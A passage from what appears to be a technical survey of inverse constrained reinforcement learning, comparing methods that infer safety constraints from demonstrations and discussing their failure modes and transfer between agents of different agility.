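Each round raises the cost of another policy that earns more reward than the demonstrators do, putting it over the budget. Suppose that demonstrators eat one ghost every two games and the budget is 0.5. The method can raise the cost of a ghost to at most 1, because any higher cost would put the demonstrators over the budget. An agent trained with this cost is also allowed to eat one ghost every two games. With a budget of 1, the cost would be 2 and the behavior would be the same, so Gaurav and colleagues can fix the budget in advance.

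The practical version simplifies step 2 by raising the average cost of the whole collection, so the convergence proof no longer applies. It also gives less weight to runs that resemble the demonstrations, because otherwise the algorithm would raise and lower the cost of the same behavior at once.

On two small grids and two versions of a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, the cost function learned by Gaurav and colleagues' method had a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.08. The error for Anwar and colleagues' method was between 0.11 and 0.27. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that the older method may need separate tuning for each constraint, so the gap could partly reflect how they tuned it.

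They also expect problems when demonstrators perform poorly, because their method would probably infer a spurious constraint under which the poor performance is optimal.

### How sure the learner should be

These methods return a single cost function, even when many would fit the demonstrations. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) have the network return a distribution instead. For each state and action, it outputs the two parameters of a *Beta distribution*, which covers numbers between 0 and 1 and describes how permissible the action might be. Training balances fitting the demonstrations against staying close to a distribution chosen in advance. The policy has to satisfy constraints drawn at random from the learned distribution, which makes it cautious where data are scarce.

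They compared this method with three others on five simulated robots and a highway simulator built from recordings of real German traffic. Every robot had a limit on how far it could go in one direction. On the highway, the car had to stay below 40 m/s or keep 20 m from other vehicles. The demonstrators were programs trained with the true rule, so they knew the right answer. The table gives the percentage of 100 test runs in which the trained agent broke the rule.

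| Task | Penalty added to the reward | Simple classifier | Alternating loop | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

No method was best on every task. The penalty method had the lowest or joint-lowest violation rate on six of the seven tasks, but often because it performed the task badly. With the highway distance rule, it averaged −17 points before any violation, compared with 4.6 for the distribution method. The distribution method scored highest on four tasks, but it broke the rule in more than half of its runs on the swimmer. The loop of Anwar and colleagues failed in 40% of runs on the half-cheetah, although the rule was the same as in their own successful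 test. Liu and colleagues had adjusted some of the rewards, so these methods may be sensitive to details of the setup.

The benchmark also tests what happens when demonstrators break the rule. Liu and colleagues added random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the recorded runs contained a violation. Agents trained on these recordings broke the rule more often and earned less. The alternating loop was the most robust, though it also did much worse at 80%. A neural method can therefore tolerate the kind of violation that makes the greedy algorithm fail, but it still learns some of the demonstrators' violations.

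Noise in the environment was less harmful. Moderate noise reduced violations for two of the methods, because it led them to infer stricter constraints. When the highway agent learned the speed and distance rules together, it broke them about as often as when it learned one at a time, but earned much less reward.

A user who has a distribution over constraints must still decide how careful to be. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The algorithm then aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. In the paper's example, some fraction of people would judge a lane change safe. The network represents uncertainty about this fraction as a Beta distribution, and the algorithm uses a value near the bottom of the distribution rather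 than the mean.

For example, suppose we start from a uniform distribution and the evidence amounts to ten comparable safe maneuvers and no unsafe ones. The mean estimate of the fraction is 0.92, but we can be 90% confident only that the true fraction exceeds 0.81. With a hundred such maneuvers, this lower bound rises to 0.98. More demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint at the same level of confidence.

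This also lets the user test whether there are enough demonstrations. If the best policy under the strict constraint earns too little reward, the user collects more demonstrations and tries again. The greedy algorithm has no such test. However, a trained network outputs the Beta distribution, so a stated confidence of 90% is only as reliable as that network.

### Learning without unsafe trials

The alternating methods train policies under constraints that are still wrong, so the learner may break the true rule often early in training. This does no harm in a simulator but would on a road. Offline methods avoid this risk by learning only from fixed recordings.

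*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) identifies ICSDICE (Quan et al., 2024) as the main earlier method of this kind. ICSDICE uses two sets of recordings, one from demonstrators who obey the constraint and one from other policies that may violate it. From these it constructs behavior that would earn more reward than the demonstrators did, and it treats the places this behavior goes as probably unsafe. It runs no new trials during training, but it needs existing recordings of behavior that may violate the constraint.

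Zhang and colleagues replace the second set with runs simulated by a model, which they train on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. They add random noise to the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and use the model to predict where the altered actions would have led. They score the result by its reward plus an estimate of the reward the agent could still collect afterward. If the altered stretch scores higher than the demonstrator's actions from the same starting point, the algorithm treats it as forbidden and raises its cost.

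A short proof by contradiction justifies this. Assume that the demonstrator is optimal and that the model and the estimates are exact. If an altered stretch scored higher and broke no rule, the demonstrator could have followed it and then continued in the best permitted way, earning more than the optimum. So any altered stretch that scores higher must break a rule somewhere. Glen Chou, one of the three authors, applied the same reasoning to whole trajectories in 2018.

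The proof doesn't identify which step breaks the rule, and the algorithm raises the average cost of the whole stretch. The proof also assumes an optimal demonstrator, but in the Pac-Man recordings, replacing one of the random moves with a sensible one would often raise the score without harming a ghost. Zhang and colleagues don't expect their assumptions to hold exactly, so they treat a higher score only as evidence that a rule was broken.

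The method, called Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), has a second source of information in the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, which describe any optimum under constraints. If a small change of action would have earned the demonstrator more reward, a constraint must be preventing it. The method trains its cost function to satisfy these conditions along the demonstrations.

In four simulated mazes, they compared the learned map of forbidden areas with the true one by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area that either covers. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43, although ICSDICE had the additional recordings. For this comparison, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest cost as forbidden under every method. The scores therefore measure how well a method locates the forbidden area, but are little evidence of whether it gets the size right.

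They then planned routes using the learned maps. The share of time spent in forbidden areas fell in every maze, for example from 17% with ICSDICE to 4% in one and from 14% to 8% in another. A planner with the true map still spent up to 6% of its time in forbidden areas because it cut across their corners.

On five robot tasks, CF-KKT learned the constraint from 50,000 recorded steps of safe behavior, while ICSDICE had another 200,000 steps from worse policies. CF-KKT averaged 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. On one ant task, it had 15 violations per thousand steps, compared with 82 for ICSDICE, and earned slightly more reward. On another, it had 3 compared with 88, but earned a tenth less reward. The ICSDICE results varied widely between training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but CF-KKT had fewer violations on all five tasks.

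When the form of the constraint is known and only one number is missing, a single demonstration can be enough to infer it. For a half-cheetah with a true limit of −3, Zhang and colleagues inferred −2.98. For an ant with the same limit, they inferred −2.05, which would keep the robot almost one unit further from the boundary than necessary. A version of ICSDICE restricted to the same form inferred −3.99 for the ant, which would let it cross the boundary.

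CF-KKT still needs a known reward that varies smoothly with the state and action. Its imagined runs also depend on a model trained only on safe behavior, and such a model is probably least accurate in places the demonstrators avoided.

### Whether a separate constraint is worth the trouble

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen and colleagues (2024) question whether most of this complexity is needed. They point out that earlier methods solve three nested problems, which makes training difficult and leads to poor results on several benchmarks. In Kim and colleagues' game, these problems are choosing the policy, the weight μ and the cost function c. Hugessen and colleagues' simplified method matches or outperforms earlier methods across a set of simulated control tasks, and it is easier to tune and to adapt to fixed data.

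A simpler method can work because the weight and the cost function appear in the game only as the product μc. If the class of cost functions includes every positive multiple of its members, an algorithm can learn the product directly. The problem is then inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known, much like learning the penalties of Glazier and colleagues.

With several tasks, this shortcut no longer works in general. The tasks share one cost function but each needs its own weight, so no single penalty works for all of them. Kim and colleagues gave this in 2023 as a reason why applying inverse reinforcement learning to the pooled demonstrations isn't enough. In the ant experiment of Anwar and colleagues, two methods that tied on the original task produced very different constraints for new robots, which suggests that good results on the original task are weak evidence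 about other uses. The simpler approach seems reasonable for an agent that stays in the setting of the demonstrations, as the Pac-Man agent does.

All the methods in this table need demonstrations and a known task reward.

| Method | What else it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | A simulator | A score from 0 to 1 for each state and action, used as a hard constraint |
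| Kim and colleagues | A simulator, a class of cost functions and preferably several tasks | One cost function shared by all tasks |
| SafeQIL | An environment in which rewards can be observed | A policy that balances reward and safety |
| Glazier and colleagues | A model of the environment and a list of features | A penalty for each feature, convertible to a probability |
| Gaurav and colleagues | A simulator and a fixed budget | A cost function that demonstrators satisfy on average |
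| Liu and colleagues | A simulator and a prior distribution | A distribution over how permissible each action is |
| Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues | A simulator and a confidence level | A constraint for that confidence level, and whether more demonstrations are needed |
| ICSDICE | Recordings of other behavior, possibly unsafe | A cost function, without new trials |
| Zhang and colleagues | A reward that varies smoothly | A cost function, without new trials or unsafe recordings |

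## What demonstrations cannot show

An inferred constraint can forbid something the real rule allows (a *false constraint*) or fail to forbid something the rule prohibits (a *missed constraint*). Someone will probably notice a false constraint, because the agent takes detours or gets stuck. A missed constraint leads the agent to break the rule, and nothing in the recordings reveals the error.

### Places nobody visited

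Shah and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows where false constraints come from. Two simulated demonstrators cross a 6×6 grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, moving up, down, left or right. The tiles are grass, rock, ordinary ground or water. One demonstrator likes grass, the other likes rock, and neither can enter the water. The algorithm received ten trajectories from each, shuffled together without labels. It repeatedly estimates which demonstrator produced each trajectory, fits a reward to each group, and adds constraints that make the whole set of trajectories more likely.

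The algorithm correctly forbade the water tiles. It also forbade several other tiles, including an ordinary one at the top right, because neither demonstrator had stepped on them.

In 50 repetitions with new demonstrations, the algorithm found 95% of the forbidden tiles on average, and 87% of the tiles it forbade were really off limits, so about one ban in eight was false. Shah and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 2%, but the 87% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to trust a particular ban. The 2% is the share of all allowed tiles that the algorithm wrongly forbade, and it is low because most tiles are allowed.

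The algorithm is most likely to infer false bans where they reduce an agent's reward the most, because forbidding an unvisited tile improves the fit to the demonstrations most when the tile is on a good route.

A short calculation, not taken from any of the papers, gives the number of recordings needed to tell a dull place from a forbidden one. Suppose that an unconstrained demonstrator would visit a place in a fraction p of runs. If the place is allowed, the chance that n independent runs all miss it anyway is

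(1 − p)^n

| p | Runs needed to bring this chance below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.665 | 3 |
| 0.269 | 10 |
| 0.09 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

In the three-route example, the short route has a value of 0.665 and the long route 0.09. The long route's value rises to 0.269 once the short route is closed.

The same formula shows why a fixed stopping threshold is risky. If a candidate only just passes a threshold d, then 1 − p equals e^(−d), so the chance that all n trajectories miss an allowed place is e^(−nd). Shah and colleagues used d = 0.05 in their 50 repetitions. With 20 trajectories, an allowed tile at that threshold has a 37% chance of going unvisited. Keeping the chance below 5% requires a threshold of about 3/n, or 0.15 for 20 trajectories. This fits their other results, in which false constraints were most common with a single demonstration and became slightly more common as the grid grew from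 5×5 to 10×10 with the number of trajectories fixed at 20.

These run counts are minimums, for three reasons. With ten candidate places, each with p = 0.09, it takes 57 runs to be 95% sure that none goes unvisited by chance, compared with 32 for a single place. The runs may also not be independent. Ten trips by a commuter who never varies the route provide little more evidence than one. Finally, p comes from a model of the demonstrator, so it is only as accurate as the model's assumptions about the demonstrator's reward and competence.

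Even a ban that passes this test may forbid more than the rule does. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that the inferred constraint also depends on how demonstrators can move, because they keep away from places where they could no longer avoid a violation.

### Rules nobody wanted to break

If scared ghosts in Pac-Man earned no points, players would rarely chase them, and games played under a rule against eating ghosts would look much like games played without it. Observing more games of the same kind would hardly help to tell whether players were following the rule.

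Yue, Li and Liu (2024) make this limit precise in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by comparing the demonstrator's choice in each state with the alternatives. If an alternative would have earned more reward, the demonstrator must have had a reason to avoid it, so it must carry a cost. Avoiding an alternative that would have earned less is no evidence of a rule. Under their formal definition, avoiding an equally good alternative is no evidence either, which seems right because people often choose between equal options by habit. But the paper's informal explanation counts an equally good path as a violation if the demonstrator never takes it.

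Many cost functions explain the same demonstrations equally well. For a hard constraint, the cost of a forbidden action can be any positive number. The demonstrations can therefore show that an action is forbidden, but not how serious a violation would be.

In two of the four grids that Yue and colleagues tested, the match between the inferred and true constraints leveled off below 100%. The inferred constraints left out forbidden cells that made no difference to the demonstrator's best route.

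Even when breaking a rule would improve the score, demonstrations may not show exactly where the rule applies. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) divide the space into cells and sample many trajectories that would have scored better than the demonstration. Each of these trajectories must pass through at least one forbidden cell, while every cell on a demonstration is allowed. They then use an integer program to search for a map that satisfies all these conditions. If a better-scoring trajectory crosses four cells and demonstrations cover three of them, the fourth must be forbidden, but if demonstrations cover only two, either of the others could be.

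Chou and colleagues show that their method can return a subset of the forbidden cells that is guaranteed to be correct. This suggests dividing cells into three groups: shown to be allowed, shown to be forbidden, and unknown. A method that labels every cell "allowed" or "forbidden" has to label the unknown cells without proof.

When inference misses a rule, the best way to recover it is to collect demonstrations of a task in which breaking the rule would earn more reward. Demonstrations of several tasks, which Kim and colleagues use to remove false constraints, can also reveal missed rules. If no demonstrations reveal the rule, someone has to write it down.

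### Taste mistaken for prohibition

When the nominal reward counts only distance, a driver who takes a longer road for its scenery makes the shorter one look forbidden. More recordings of the same driver would only strengthen this false inference.

One alternative to taking the reward as given is to learn it from the demonstrations too. On a 5×5 grid, Shah and colleagues' method had a mean squared error of 0.027 for the constraints, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that take the reward as given. Most of this improvement probably comes from fitting a reward at all rather than from fitting a separate one to each of the two demonstrators. Over 50 repetitions, fitting one reward to both demonstrators gave an error of 0.027 and fitting two gave 0.023, a difference much smaller than the variation between repetitions.

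But learning rewards and constraints together creates a new ambiguity. In the 6×6 grid, water had a negative weight in the fitted rewards and the algorithm also forbade it, so the reward and the constraint both accounted for the same avoidance.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) analyzes the reverse problem, where the constraint is known and the reward isn't. In its example, a somewhat random demonstrator chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth 2, and is allowed to take the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, it would take the better action 88% of the time. With the limit, it does so 75% of the time, and that rate would be the same if the better action were worth 5 or 100. Once a constraint takes effect, an observer can no longer tell from the behavior how much the demonstrator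 wanted to go further.

The same 75% also fits a demonstrator who has no limit and values the better action at 1.1. Lifting the limit would move the first demonstrator to 88% and leave the second at 75%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to carry over to new constraints and slightly different environments only if it equals the true reward up to an added constant. If the reward could be any function, demonstrations from a single environment don't determine it that precisely. One obstacle is that rewards can contain terms that cancel out along a run, such as a penalty for entering a room and an equal bonus on the next move.

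They offer a test for when the reward can be recovered exactly. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and no combination of those features may match either the canceling reward terms or the cost in the constraint. Anyone who knows how the environment works can check this by comparing the ranks of a few matrices. Shah and colleagues' grid would fail the test because water is both a feature of the reward and what the constraint forbids.

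They also calculate how many demonstrations are enough for the learned policy to do nearly as well as the demonstrator. With ten features between 0 and 1, a permitted shortfall of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 19,000 trajectories. Because this is a worst-case guarantee, far fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantee covers performance in the original setting, not whether the learned reward is the true one.

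*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents CoCoRL, a method that infers constraints without using the demonstrators' rewards. It describes each demonstrator by average feature counts. If two policies stay within a cost budget, so does any mixture of them. Suppose one safe driver averages four hard stops and no lane changes per trip, while another averages no hard stops and four lane changes. A policy that averages two of each is then also safe, provided that the costs are weighted sums of these features. This guarantee holds regardless of what the drivers wanted or how efficiently they drove, as long as both obeyed the rules.

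CoCoRL's drawback is its caution. It rejects a policy with three of each because that policy isn't a mixture of the two drivers. It also rejects a policy with one of each, because it doesn't assume that doing less of something is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set of policies larger than the one CoCoRL accepts is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. If the demonstrators are close to optimal and pursue enough different goals, the set grows until the caution no longer reduces reward. In a driving simulation, CoCoRL learned constraints that led to safe driving, while methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often produced unsafe policies.

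Lindner and colleagues also prove that replacing a budget with an inferred reward can be unsafe even when the reward fits perfectly. Suppose a player may eat one ghost every two games on average, and the best policy is to eat one in half of the games, chosen at random. A reward that makes this policy optimal must give eating and not eating equal value. Eating a ghost in every game is then also optimal, but it exceeds the budget.

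A compromise is to assume that the range of possible task rewards is known but the actual one is not. With this assumption, *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) infers a single overall reward, then splits it into a task part and a constraint part that lead to policies as different as possible.

### Careless demonstrators

A demonstrator's carelessness can make the inferred constraints too strict or too loose. Shorter routes look forbidden if the demonstrator takes a needlessly long one, and a violation looks allowed if the demonstrator breaks a rule by accident.

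Chou and colleagues handle inefficiency by assuming a limit on it. If a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the best permitted cost, they can infer that a trajectory breaks a rule only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. For example, if a driver takes 12 minutes and δ is 0.2, a 9-minute route must be forbidden, but the driver may simply have overlooked an 11-minute route. Raising δ reduces the number of false constraints inferred but leaves more real ones undetected.

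Accidental violations are more difficult to handle with hard constraints, because a single slip removes the rule. If 1% of runs contain a slip, the 32 runs needed to resolve doubt about a place with p = 0.09 will include at least one slip more than a quarter of the time. The 299 runs needed at p = 0.01 will include one 95% of the time. Collecting more runs therefore reduces false constraints but makes it more likely that a slip will cause a real one to be missed.

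We can still infer a rule from demonstrations that occasionally break it if we compare rates instead of checking whether a violation ever happened. If a model without the rule predicts about 66 visits in 100 runs and the recordings contain one, a rule is still a much better explanation than chance. Methods that infer penalties or scores make this comparison implicitly, but the agent may also learn to break the rule occasionally.

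### Features that cannot express the rule

Suppose drivers keep a gap of at least 20 meters in dry weather and 40 meters in rain, but the recordings don't include the weather. The recordings contain many safe 20-meter gaps, so an algorithm that infers a single minimum distance will choose 20 meters. An agent that obeys this constraint follows too closely whenever it rains.

Real gaps also depend on speed and traffic, as in the merging example from Liu and colleagues. A neural network given the full state can learn such a pattern without a list of features, but only if the state includes the relevant conditions. Chou and colleagues' method works with any features, but someone has to supply them.

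To look for a missing feature, one can split the recordings by a factor that might matter, infer the constraint separately for each part, and see whether the results differ. Each part contains fewer runs, so (1 − p)^n has to be recalculated for each one.

### Rules about the past, exceptions and duties

Most of these methods assign a cost to a state and an action. Some rules don't fit that form.

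Suppose the rule in Pac-Man were "eat at most one ghost per game". Whether eating a ghost was allowed would depend on whether the player had already eaten one, which the ghosts' current positions don't show. The demonstrations would include eaten ghosts, so a method that looks only at current positions would find no rule. An average budget of one ghost per game doesn't capture the rule either, because it permits two in one game and none in the next.

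The simplest fix is to add the missing history to the state, in this case a count of the ghosts eaten so far. When nobody knows which part of the history matters, a designer can instead assign a cost to the whole trajectory. Liu and colleagues note that a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences, can predict such a cost even when it isn't a sum over steps. Chou and colleagues write that their method also extends to constraints that don't separate into steps. But a cost for the whole trajectory doesn't identify the step that broke the rule, which probably makes training harder.

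Exceptions to a constraint are hard to infer because they are rare. Drivers don't cross a solid line unless something blocks their lane. If the recordings include no blocked lanes, the algorithm forbids crossing, and the agent waits behind a broken-down truck forever. If they include even one where the driver crosses, the algorithm drops the hard constraint. Replacing the constraint with a penalty doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty lets the agent cross whenever crossing saves enough time.

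A better candidate is "crosses the line while the lane is clear". It still needs enough evidence from trips with a blocked lane, since only those count toward n. If one trip in 50 has a blocked lane, collecting 32 of them takes about 1,600 trips. Asking an experienced driver to demonstrate the exception takes much less effort.

Duties require an action instead of forbidding one, but some are easy to rewrite as bans. "Signal before turning" becomes "don't turn without signaling", which the usual methods can infer if the state records the signal. When signaling takes no time, an unconstrained driver would do it about half the time, so five turns with a signal are enough to bring (1 − p)^n, the chance that such a driver would signal on every turn, below 5%. Such a ban can fail badly in unusual circumstances. For example, if the signal breaks, the agent has no permitted way to turn.

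Violations of other duties cannot be tied to a single moment. A robot that must return to its charger by evening breaks the rule only if the whole day passes without a visit. To capture this rule, the robot's state must include the time and a record of visits, or the cost must apply to the whole trajectory. CoCoRL can preserve duties that hold on average. For example, if every demonstrator checks the mirrors at least 20 times per trip on average, so does any mixture of their policies.

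### Asking for better demonstrations

Many of these problems arise because nobody chose the demonstrations to settle the open questions. Some newer methods choose what data to collect next.

Yue and colleagues study a learner that doesn't know how the environment works. In each state it visits, it observes the demonstrator's choice and the result of its own action. The first algorithm, BEAR, sends the learner where the bound on its error is largest. The second, PCSE, considers only policies that could still turn out to be optimal, so it spends less time on irrelevant states. For both algorithms, the number of samples guaranteed to be enough grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the permitted error roughly quadruples it.

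Of the six strategies compared on the four grids, PCSE needed the fewest samples to learn, and the resulting policies performed about equally well. But exploring before the constraints are clear can violate them, so this approach suits simulators better than real roads.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose where each demonstration starts and ends. Their method rests on the fact that a shortest path around an obstacle presses against it like a taut string, and the points of contact reveal the boundary. It repeats four steps:

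1. Find the points where the existing demonstrations press against something unknown.
2. Fit a *Gaussian process* to them, a statistical model that estimates the boundary and how uncertain the estimate is in each place.
3. Draw several plausible boundaries from the model and find the most uncertain point on each.
4. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest path should touch the boundary there, and request a demonstration.

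Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random, measuring how often each learned constraint misclassified points in the space. The error counts below follow from the accuracies they report.

| Simulated task | Points tested | Errors with chosen demonstrations | Errors with random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle, first obstacle | 2,500 | 1 | 53 |
| Wheeled vehicle, second obstacle | 2,500 | 0 | 22 |
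| Wheeled vehicle, third obstacle | 2,500 | 11 | 127 |
| Quadcopter | 27,000 | about 220 | about 1,560 |

Most of the difference was near the edges of the obstacles. The method also did better on a physical robot arm with seven joints, though Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for it because a seven-dimensional space is difficult to sample.

These results depend on demonstrators taking the shortest path, as they did in the simulations. A request for a demonstration can also be unsafe, because for some starts and goals the algorithm required only an estimated 30% probability that the point was allowed. A human demonstrator would therefore have to be free to refuse.

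The idea applies to simple settings too. To test for a rule against eating ghosts, one could start a game with a scared ghost in the corridor between Pac-Man and the last dot, so that obeying the rule requires an obvious detour. If an inferred constraint is suspected to be false, one could choose a task whose best route runs through the place it forbids. A careful demonstrator who takes that route shows in a single run that the constraint is false.

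### A short audit

Someone who has inferred a constraint can check it as follows:

1. **Count the evidence.** For each ban, count the runs in which the demonstrator had a real opportunity to do the forbidden thing, and calculate (1 − p)^n. Treat any ban above 5% as unknown and collect more demonstrations. The method of Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues can report by itself when there are too few for a chosen confidence level.
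2. **Change the assumptions.** Repeat the inference with a different nominal reward, threshold and level of competence. A ban that disappears under a reasonable alternative rests on the assumptions more than on the recordings.
3. **List the rules that should be there.** Include exceptions, duties and rules about the past. Estimate how often an unconstrained demonstrator would break each one. If the answer is almost never, request a demonstration in which breaking the rule would pay, or write the rule by hand.
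4. **Test for both errors.** Keep some recordings out of training. If one of them enters a forbidden place, the ban is probably false. Correct demonstrations can't expose a missed constraint, so run the trained agent in a simulator and have someone who knows the rules watch it.
5. **Measure task performance too.** An agent that does very little breaks few rules. In one of the mazes that Zhang and colleagues used, an imitation method called IQ-Learn spent only 0.1% of its time in forbidden areas, but it reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points.

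## Using an inferred constraint on a different agent

Many rules, such as speed limits, apply to every agent in an environment, so Anwar and colleagues suggest learning them from one agent and giving them to others. This works only if the inferred constraint depends on the rule alone. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), Mohamad Qadri and colleagues proved that, even with perfect data, the inferred constraint generally also depends on how well the demonstrator could brake and steer.

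### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

The *failure set* F contains the states in which the agent has already broken the rule, such as a car touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains the states from which the agent can no longer avoid breaking it. It includes all of F, plus states such as a car a few meters from the tree but moving too fast to stop or swerve.

More exactly, a state is safe if some policy keeps the agent out of F forever, whatever disturbances it meets, such as wind or a slippery road. The tube is the set of all unsafe states. It therefore depends on the agent's *dynamics*, meaning how the state changes in response to the agent's actions, while F depends only on the rule.

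Suppose several cars drive toward a wall under the rule "do not hit the wall", and they can brake but not steer. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so its tube contains every state in which the wall is closer than that.

| Speed | Tube of a car that brakes at 5 m/s² | Tube of a car that brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | closer than 10 m | closer than 6.25 m |
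| 20 m/s | closer than 40 m | closer than 25 m |
| 30 m/s | closer than 90 m | closer than 56.25 m |

A careful driver might be 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s in the second car, but never in the first. Recordings from the two cars therefore lead to different inferred constraints, even though both drivers follow the same rule.

### Why demonstrations cannot separate the two sets

Qadri and colleagues first prove a lemma showing that staying out of F permits exactly the same policies as staying out of the tube. Any policy that enters the tube ends up in F, and F is part of the tube, so a policy that avoids one also avoids the other. The best of these policies are therefore the same whatever the reward, and a demonstrator who earns as much reward as possible while staying out of F behaves identically to one who does so while staying out of the tube. More recordings can't show which of the two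 a demonstrator is avoiding.

The same argument works for any set that contains F and lies inside the tube. A driver whose car brakes at 5 m/s² would behave no differently if told to stay out of the tube of the car that brakes at 8 m/s².

The lemma needs qualifying when the demonstrator meets only light winds. By definition, a state is in the tube if the worst possible disturbance would make failure unavoidable. In light winds, the demonstrator may pass through such a state unharmed. The recordings then show that the state is survivable, so the inferred set would be closer to a tube calculated for the winds the demonstrator met.

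The lemma leaves open which of the indistinguishable sets an algorithm will return. The main theorem shows that a common type of algorithm returns the largest, which is the whole tube. The argument has three steps:

1. Start with no constraint and train a policy to maximize reward plus *entropy*, a bonus for varied behavior. Because of the bonus, this policy visits every state with some probability.
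2. Assume that the demonstrator maximizes the same total while obeying the rule. The demonstrator then visits every state outside the tube with some probability, and no state inside it.
3. Train a classifier to tell the policy's states from the demonstrator's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score ln( ρ_policy(s) / ρ_demonstrator(s) ), where ρ measures how often each of them visits s.

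If the policy visits a state twice as often as the demonstrator does, the score is ln 2, or about 0.7. Inside the tube, the demonstrator's frequency is zero and the score is infinite, so forbidding the states with infinite scores forbids exactly the tube.

The theorem assumes exact training, unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function. Its most demanding assumption is that the demonstrator visits every safe state. Any safe state missing from the recordings also gets an infinite score. Qadri and colleagues note that with several tasks, the demonstrators only have to cover the safe states collectively. Real drivers also brake earlier than they have to, so an inferred set will usually be larger than the tube.

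Methods that don't compare visit frequencies can return less than the tube. The method of Chou and colleagues, which uses a known model of the dynamics, needs only one forbidden cell on each better-scoring trajectory. If a faster route runs through an obstacle, the obstacle's own cells are enough to explain why no demonstrator took it, so the method doesn't have to forbid the approach as well. The cells it can guarantee are forbidden belong to the rule itself, so they are forbidden for any agent under the same rule, but there may be few of them.

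### A test with two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car whose state is its position and heading. The controls can change the speed and the turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction in the agile version, and by up to 0.7 in the clumsy version. Both cars roll forward at 0.6 by default, so the agile car can reverse at 0.9 and the clumsy one at only 0.1. Disturbances push the cars by up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally. Only the agile car can therefore back away from an obstacle in front of it against the strongest push.

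The hidden rule was to stay out of a circle of radius 1. For each car, they trained demonstrators that were given the circle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues and counted a state as forbidden if its score, on a scale from −1 to 1, was above 0.6. For comparison, they calculated each car's true tube numerically on a grid of 8 million cells.

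Both the calculated tube and the inferred set were larger for the clumsy car. On the published maps, each car's inferred set resembles its calculated tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations.

The numerical evidence is harder to interpret. The paper reports accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, averaged over three training runs, as support for the theorem. But according to the caption, the scores compare the inferred set with the failure set, not the tube. If the caption is right, high scores for the clumsy car would count against the theorem, because that car's tube should differ from the failure set. The visual match is therefore better evidence, though it comes from only one simple system.

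Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, provide indirect support. They used an inferred constraint to label states as safe or unsafe, then used these labels to train a filter that corrects an unsafe controller. On a pendulum, the labels correctly marked most failure states and most states that lead to failure. The filtered controller failed in 0.2% of runs on the pendulum and 1.8% on a simulated car, about as rarely as with true labels. On a quadrotor drone, it crashed in 17% of runs, compared with 1.5% with true labels. In each case, the same system gave the demonstrations and used the filter.

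### Moving a constraint between agents

Inferring the tube helps on the demonstrator's own system, because a learner that already knows which states make failure unavoidable has fewer policies to search through. On another system, the effect depends on which agent is more agile and on how the new agent uses the constraint. Qadri and colleagues inferred these effects by comparing the sets, without training either car on the other's constraint.

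A constraint learned from a clumsy demonstrator makes an agile agent too cautious. In the braking example, the car that brakes at 8 m/s² would have to stay 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, although it needs only 25 m to stop. If it started 30 m from the wall at that speed, it would be in a forbidden state, and no policy could satisfy the constraint even though the car could stop in time.

The opposite case, in which a clumsy agent uses an agile agent's constraint, is less clear. The January 2025 version of the paper warns that the clumsy agent will probably enter unsafe states while it is still exploring. The later version says the clumsy agent will end up with the right policy if the demonstrator was agile enough for its tube to equal F. Both can be true, because the policy hasn't learned to look ahead until it is fully trained.

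The later version also claims that if the demonstrator was only moderately agile, a clumsier agent will be too cautious. This seems wrong. The demonstrator's tube contains F and lies inside the clumsier agent's tube, so by the lemma's argument, staying out of the demonstrator's tube permits the clumsier agent the same policies as staying out of F. In the braking example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² and plans to stay out of the other car's tube must start braking 40 m from the wall, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop.

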